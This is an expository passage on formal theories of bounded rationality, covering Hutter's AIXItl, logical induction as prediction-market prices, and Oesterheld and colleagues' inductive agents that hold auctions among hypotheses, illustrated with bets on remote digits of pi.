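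Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues describe behaviour that is harder to explain by a shortage of resources. In a 1975 study by Batson, people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fake news report that the New Testament's writers had known this to be false. Those who didn't believe the report kept their faith as it was, while those who believed it became more convinced that Jesus was divine. Anna reached the wrong verdict because she stopped listening, but the second group took in the evidence and accepted it. Limited time or memory could explain why they changed their minds too little, but not why their faith grew stronger. A theorist could suppose that they valued their faith for its own sake, but this would be an assumption about what people want, not about how much they can compute.

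## Betting on digits of pi: rational belief without a list of states

A theorist normally has to specify the possible states and their probabilities to say which method of thinking is best for an agent. Some computer scientists avoid this by comparing the agent with competitors whose computation is also limited. They call the agent rational if no competitor does systematically better. The competitors may be programs, traders in a market, or hypotheses about what to do.

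### Running every short program

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those that a short program can describe, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and some of them never stop. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter therefore also describes a limited version, now known as AIXItl.

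AIXItl considers every program that is at most $l$ bits long and takes at most $t$ steps to choose each action. Besides an action, each program produces a rating, its estimate of the reward it will collect. A program with inflated ratings would beat better ones, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs it proves never overestimate their reward. Before each action, it runs the remaining programs and follows the one with the highest rating.

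Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well, judged by AIXI's weighting of environments, as any program within the limits that has a short proof that its ratings are sound. The guarantee doesn't cover a program without such a proof, even if it performs very well.

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* puts the computation for each action at about $2^l \times t$, since there are about $2^l$ programs to run. If $l$ is 100 bits, just enough to store a twelve-letter word, and each program runs for one second, each action would take about $10^{30}$ seconds, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. For any fixed $l$, this slowdown is a constant factor, which asymptotic bounded optimality ignores.

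### Prices for mathematical claims

AIXItl relies on proofs, but agents often have to act on mathematical claims they can't yet prove or refute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats an agent's probabilities for such claims as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays \$1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. The agent sets new prices every day and must be willing to buy or sell any number of shares at those prices.

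Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. By day $n$, for example, it might have found every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The agent has to set sensible prices before the proofs arrive.

A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell. It is efficient if its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$.

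Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and the theorem prover proves it on day 10. By then, a trader that buys one share a day has spent \$5 on ten shares worth \$10. It gains another 50 cents every day after that, so its profit grows without limit although it never had more than \$5 at risk. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market.

The formal definition also has to value shares in claims that are still undecided. Let $D_n$ be the statements proved by day $n$ and $H_n$ the trader's cash and shares on that day. A world $W$ labels every claim true or false in a way that agrees with $D_n$ and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if the set of values

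$$\{\,W(H_n) : n \geq 1,\; W \text{ agrees with } D_n\,\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. Some of these worlds contain contradictions that the theorem prover hasn't reached yet, so they are impossible worlds. But they serve only to value the traders' holdings, and the agent doesn't have to list them or give each one a probability.

This definition also counts profits from claims that nobody ever settles. Suppose arithmetic proves that at least one of two claims is true but can't prove either one. A trader that buys ten shares in the first at 20 cents and ten in the second at 30 cents spends \$5. Once the theorem prover shows that at least one claim is true, the shares are worth at least \$10 in every remaining world.

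A logical inductor is an agent whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. This condition is weaker than the one in an older argument for the laws of probability, which says that nobody should be able to sell a rational agent a set of bets that is certain to lose. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that only a logically omniscient agent could meet the older condition. A bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that the agent doesn't can offer it a bet that is certain to lose.

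### Setting prices that no trader can exploit

The agent can protect itself because it knows how each trader will respond to any prices it sets. Suppose there is only one claim, and at a price of $p$ dollars a trader orders $10 \times (0.3 - p)$ shares, where a negative number means selling. If the agent sets the price at 30 cents, the trader does nothing. If a trader would buy at any price, the agent can charge \$1, which is the most a share can be worth.

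Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Without this rule, a trader could profit at every price from a claim such as "this claim is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents", by buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or above. Under the rule, a trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between, where it makes no profit.

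With many claims, the trader's order for one may depend on the prices of the others. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, there is still a set of prices at which the trader can't gain. A computer can search for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. Its total gain therefore stays below \$1, however many days it trades.

There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the algorithm combines them into one. It numbers them and adds up their orders, weighting those of trader $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars by $2^{-k-b}$. The budgets prevent one trader's unlimited losses from cancelling out another's gains. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. The agent sets its prices so that the combined trader gains less than \$1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

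The algorithm finds these prices by trying one set of prices after another. With 100 claims priced to the nearest cent, there are about $10^{200}$ possible sets of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that it doesn't use its resources efficiently or select which questions to work on.

### The price of a remote digit

Savage's digit of pi is a natural test of such a theory. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of claims of the form "digit $k$ of pi is a 7". The position $k$ grows so fast along the sequence that on day $n$ the agent can write down the $n$th claim but cannot feasibly calculate the digit. They prove that if about a tenth of these digits are 7s, and no efficient method can pick out a group of them with a different proportion of 7s, then the price of the $n$th claim on day $n$ approaches 10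 cents as $n$ grows.

To see why, suppose the price kept returning to 15 cents. A trader could sell a share at that price, wait for the theorem prover to settle the claim, and then sell another. It would receive 15 cents per share and pay out \$1 a tenth of the time, for an average gain of 5 cents. It could repeat this endlessly and so exploit the market. If the price kept returning to 6 cents, a trader could buy instead and gain an average of 4 cents per share.

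If the digits had a pattern, the price would come to reflect it. Suppose an efficient rule picked out digits of which a quarter were 7s. A trader that paid 10 cents a share for claims that these digits are 7s would gain 15 cents a share on average, so in the long run the price of those claims must rise to 25 cents.

The 10-cent price for each claim is temporary. When the theorem prover reaches the digit, the price moves to \$1 or \$0. Before then, the price can change as the prover proves new theorems and traders find patterns in them. This gives the agent a rule for revising its probabilities, which the box example lacked.

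Prices can also be right long before a proof exists. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program on a particular input would prove it for that input, but might take years. A trader could buy the claim "the output is 0, 1 or 2" for one input after another whenever the price was too low. The price of the $n$th such claim on day $n$ therefore approaches \$1, however long the program takes to run. The prices of the three separate outputs must also eventually add up to about \$1, even if nobody can predict which one will occur.

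### Estimates and promises

If an agent uses these prices as probabilities and takes the option with the highest expected utility, it never sees the rewards it would have received from the other options, so its mistakes about them go uncorrected. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives.

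In their theory, the agent faces an endless sequence of decision problems, each with a finite set of options. In round $t$ it chooses an option, estimates the reward as $e_t$, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It tries to maximize its reward in the current round and ignores how its choice affects later rounds.

The competitors are hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward $h_t$. The theorist chooses which hypotheses to include, for example all programs of up to 8 megabytes. The usual choice is all hypotheses that a computer can evaluate within a certain time.

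Oesterheld and colleagues place two conditions on the agent. The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \leq 0$$

This condition doesn't restrict the agent's choices. An agent could take the worst option every time, as long as it expected no more than it got.

The second condition concerns hypotheses that outpromise the agent, meaning that $h_t$ is higher than $e_t$. If a hypothesis does this infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some set of rounds $M$. The hypothesis's record after $T$ rounds is

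$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \leq T}(r_t - h_t).$$

This record must fall without limit over the rounds in which the hypothesis outpromises the agent. For example, a hypothesis that promises 0.9 but yields 0.5 on each test has a record of −4 after ten tests and −40 after a hundred. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis, but must keep testing it. The tests can become steadily rarer, so they need not lower the agent's average reward.

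A hypothesis whose promises always hold never has a negative record. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times, and after that must estimate at least as much as the hypothesis promises. By the first condition, the agent must then earn that much on average. An agent that meets both conditions is a "boundedly rational inductive agent".

### A sure payment or a binary digit

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the theory with a choice between a sure payment of 0.6 and an option that pays the $10^{100}$th binary digit of pi. The digit is 0 or 1, and computers will probably never be able to calculate it. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance, the bet is worth ½, so the sure payment is the sensible choice.

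The agent now faces this choice repeatedly, with a more remote digit each time. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and predicts a reward of 0.6. This prediction is always correct, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.6 in every round, and its average reward must approach 0.6. If the agent bets in a fraction $q$ of the rounds, its average reward is $0.6 - 0.1q$, so $q$ must shrink towards zero.

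Another hypothesis might recommend the bet and promise 0.7. The agent has to test this hypothesis infinitely often, but each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.2 on average. After 100 tests the record is about −20, and the agent is right to keep rejecting the hypothesis.

When the sure payment is only 0.4, a hypothesis can recommend the bet and promise 0.49. Its tests earn 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test, and the agent can't keep rejecting it forever. The same is true for any promise below ½, so the agent's estimate must approach at least ½, and to earn that much the agent must bet in nearly every round. The promise has to be slightly below ½ because the record of a hypothesis that promised exactly ½ would drift up and down by chance.

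Finally, suppose the sure payment alternates between 0.4 and 0.6:

| The agent's rule | Average when the sure payment is 0.4 | Average when it is 0.6 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure payment | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Always bet on the digit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Bet only when the sure payment is 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

The two conditions require an overall average of at least 0.55. An agent that can't predict the digits can achieve this only by following the last rule in nearly every round.

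All this assumes that the agent cannot predict the digits. They appear random, but as far as Oesterheld and colleagues know, it is an open question whether one can guess the $n$th digit better than chance in fewer than about $n$ steps.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero and receives a small allowance over time. It bids the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

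A hypothesis that promises too much loses money whenever it wins, and soon it can't afford high bids. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited total allowance over time, so one that the agent keeps rejecting must have lost an unlimited amount in its tests, as the second condition requires.

The first condition holds because the hypotheses can't go into debt. Whenever the agent overestimates a reward, the winner loses the difference, which can only come from allowances or earlier gains. The agent's total overestimation therefore never exceeds the total allowance. In one example, hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. Together, the hypotheses receive less than 24 in the first million rounds, so the agent overestimates by less than 0.000024 per round on average.

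The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses, because it introduces them gradually and runs only finitely many in each round. Some extra time is necessary, because otherwise one of the hypotheses could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis, and the second condition would fail.

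AIXItl requires a proof that a program never overestimates its own performance, whereas the auction accepts any promise from a hypothesis and identifies false promises through experience.

### Why the hypotheses make promises

A simpler theory would let the agent try different rules and follow the one with the highest average reward. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can fail if the agent tries the rules in different circumstances. Suppose half the rounds are poor, offering a choice between rewards of 0.2 and 0.4, and half are rich, offering a choice between 0.6 and 0.9. One rule always takes the larger number. Another takes the smallest number above ½, or the larger number if neither is above ½. An agent that tried the first rule only in poor rounds and the second only in rich rounds would see averages of 0.4 and 0.6, and would prefer the second rule even though it is worse overall.

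Promises prevent this mistake because the better rule can promise 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones, and keeps both promises whenever the agent tests it. The agent must therefore eventually earn 0.9 in nearly all the rich rounds.

A common alternative standard is regret, the difference between what the agent received and what it could have received by choosing differently. Regret is a poor standard when the rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes option A. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, A pays $1/4 + p/2$ and option B pays $p/4$ more than A. An agent that always takes A ($p = 1$) receives 0.75, but its regret is 0.25 because B would have paid 1. An agent that always takes B ($p = 0$) has no regret but receives only 0.25. Minimising regret therefore leads to the smaller reward, whereas a boundedly rational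 inductive agent that doesn't randomise learns to take A.

Another case makes a logically omniscient agent contradict itself. One option pays ½ for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure ½, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose, and this knowledge would always give it a reason to choose the other. The inductive agent avoids the contradiction and learns to take the sure ½. A hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a payoff of ½ is always correct, while the other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

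When two such agents play each other, the conditions allow many outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs divided by four, each player receives ¾ if both cooperate and ¼ if both defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can learn to cooperate in nearly every round, although each cares only about the current one. In their construction, an agent tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting, but only in occasional rounds when the other player also defects. If the hypothesis predicted a payoff of 1, it fails the test because the agent receives only ¼.

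This result is interesting, but it is also a weakness. Defecting would have given a reward of 1 in any ordinary round, but the agent never tests the hypothesis there. The second condition requires infinitely many tests, but doesn't require them to be typical of the rounds in which the hypothesis makes promises.

### How long the limit can take

The conditions on logical inductors and inductive agents all concern long-run behavior. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if you change its prices on day 23, for instance by setting them all to zero. Similarly, an agent choosing between the sure 0.6 and the digit could bet on the digit in each of the first million rounds and still meet both of Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions. It could even keep betting in rounds 10 million, 100 million and so on forever, because these mistakes become too rare to affect the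 average.

Jesse Clifton and a coauthor raise a related doubt in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They can't find a meaning of "good performance" that respects an agent's ultimate goals and also, by itself, gives the agent much guidance. The standards they discuss include the one from logical induction.

The known algorithms provide some guarantees at finite times, but these can be very weak. In the logical induction algorithm, the weights on the traders imply that trader $k$ can gain at most $3 \times 2^{k+1}$ dollars if it never risks as much as \$1. This limit is \$12 for the first trader on the list and more than $10^{30}$ dollars for the hundredth. If the hundredth trader were the first to notice a mistake in the prices, it could earn 5 cents a day for about $10^{32}$ days without exceeding its limit. The algorithm might correct the mistake much sooner, but the proof doesn't show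 that it will.

The auction can be just as slow. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure 0.4 and a bet on a digit. Hypothesis 1 recommends the sure payment and promises 0.4, hypothesis 1,000 recommends the bet and promises 0.49, and the others promise nothing. Hypothesis 1,000 can't win until it has more than 0.4 in its account, which takes more than $10^{173,000}$ rounds with an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$. With an allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\,i^2)$, which also satisfies the theory, it takes about 40 billion. But the larger allowance raises the limit on average overestimation after a million rounds from 0.000024 to about 0.0033. The two versions are equally rational by both conditions.

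Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computer program can calculate, for every provable claim and every level below \$1, such as 99 cents, a day after which a logical inductor's price for the claim will stay above that level. Such a program could be used to decide which claims are provable, which no program can do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticises the theory for giving no useful estimates of how much computation a task requires and no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve.

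Oesterheld and colleagues accept much of this. Their theory doesn't determine how best to use ten hours on a particular computer, or at what odds to bet on an unsolved conjecture, and they believe no theory could do so for every problem. Unlike the designer of a bounded-optimal program, they can construct their agent without specifying how likely each environment is, but they guarantee sensible behaviour only in the long run.

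Someone offered a single choice between a bet on the $10^{100}$th digit of pi and a sure 0.6 could therefore choose either without violating the theory. The theory's best argument for the sure payment is that any agent that meets both conditions and can't predict the digits will eventually take it in nearly every such case. This argument is more persuasive for a person who has already seen many digits of pi and found no pattern, since that experience partly substitutes for the earlier rounds.
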